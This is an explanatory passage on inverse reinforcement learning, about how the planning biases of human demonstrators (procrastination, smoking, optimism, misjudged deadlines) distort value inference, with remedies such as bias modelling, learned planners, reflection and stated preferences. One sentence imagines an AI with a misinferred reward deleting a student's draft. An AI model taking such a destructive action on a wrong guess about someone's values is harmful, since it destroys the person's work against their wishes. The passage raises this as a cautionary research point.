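The apprentice does inherit the demonstrator's mistakes. An apprentice that copies Alice waits until the last day and incurs only the small penalty for delay, while one that copies Bob smokes. In the 99-day case, the apprentice continues the boring task after the short-cut appears, because the old feature totals give it no reason to stop. A designer who already knows that smoking is bad can build that in, as Syed and Schapire did with car crashes, but the demonstration doesn't provide this knowledge.

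Matching feature expectations is also the wrong method for building an assistant. Matching the behavior of Bob, who smokes, would produce a machine that smokes too, which wouldn't help him. To help him, an assistant has to know something about what he values.

### Modelling the bias

Because people's mistakes follow patterns, an analyst can include those patterns in the behavioural model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice. Researchers have developed IRL methods for people who discount hyperbolically, dislike risk or hold false beliefs about the dynamics.

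A known bias can even make a person's choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes on the far side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer can tell which reward is larger.

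This remedy assumes that the analyst has identified the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, because people underestimate how long work takes. An analyst who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system that acted on this inferred reward could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

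Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes an environment and a reward and produces a policy, and searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They also had to assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the reward for some of the tasks.

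In 2019, researchers tested whether an algorithm could learn how demonstrators plan instead of assuming a particular bias. They used simulated demonstrators who moved around a grid. Some were overconfident, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. Learning the planner could lead to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the planner, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. They expected the method to improve with better neural planners, so the 2019 result is a poor guide to what the approach could achieve now.

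The assumptions would remain even with a perfect planner. A clinic could ask a therapist to maximise function and ignore discomfort for a few practice cases, and learn the planner from the therapist's mistakes. This would help with ordinary sessions only if the therapist made the same kinds of mistake in them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

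### Reflection and stated preferences

Another option is to give some choices more weight than others. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they have spent more time thinking, consulted experts or tried out the alternatives. Predicting what someone would choose after enough reflection might then reveal their values. For Bob, the relevant choice might be the one he would make after a month without cigarettes and a long talk with a doctor.

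This assumes that reflection brings people closer to their values instead of just changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Someone also has to decide how long Bob should reflect and whom he should consult, and different choices could lead to different answers. Steinhardt and Evans say the idea remains difficult to turn into a practical and safe algorithm.

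An analyst can also ask people directly what they value, or have them compare outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* recommends combining IRL with other data, and cites work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) that used both demonstrations and human preferences to train programs to play Atari games. Comparisons avoid some of the difficulties of inferring goals from long plans. For example, Alice could say on the first day that she much prefers a finished paper to a free afternoon, so the analyst wouldn't have to infer that from eight days of delay.

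Inferring values from people's comparisons between options also requires a behavioural model, such as the Bradley–Terry model, and that model can be wrong. People may misunderstand the options, give the answer they think is expected, or judge an outcome they have never experienced. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to answers as well as actions, so an analyst has to assume that the answers are at least roughly sincere and informed.

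A second source is useful mainly because its errors may differ from those of the first. If Bob says he wants to stop and then buys another packet, the analyst at least knows that the model needs checking. Combining the two sources into one reward requires deciding how much each should count, which is another normative assumption.
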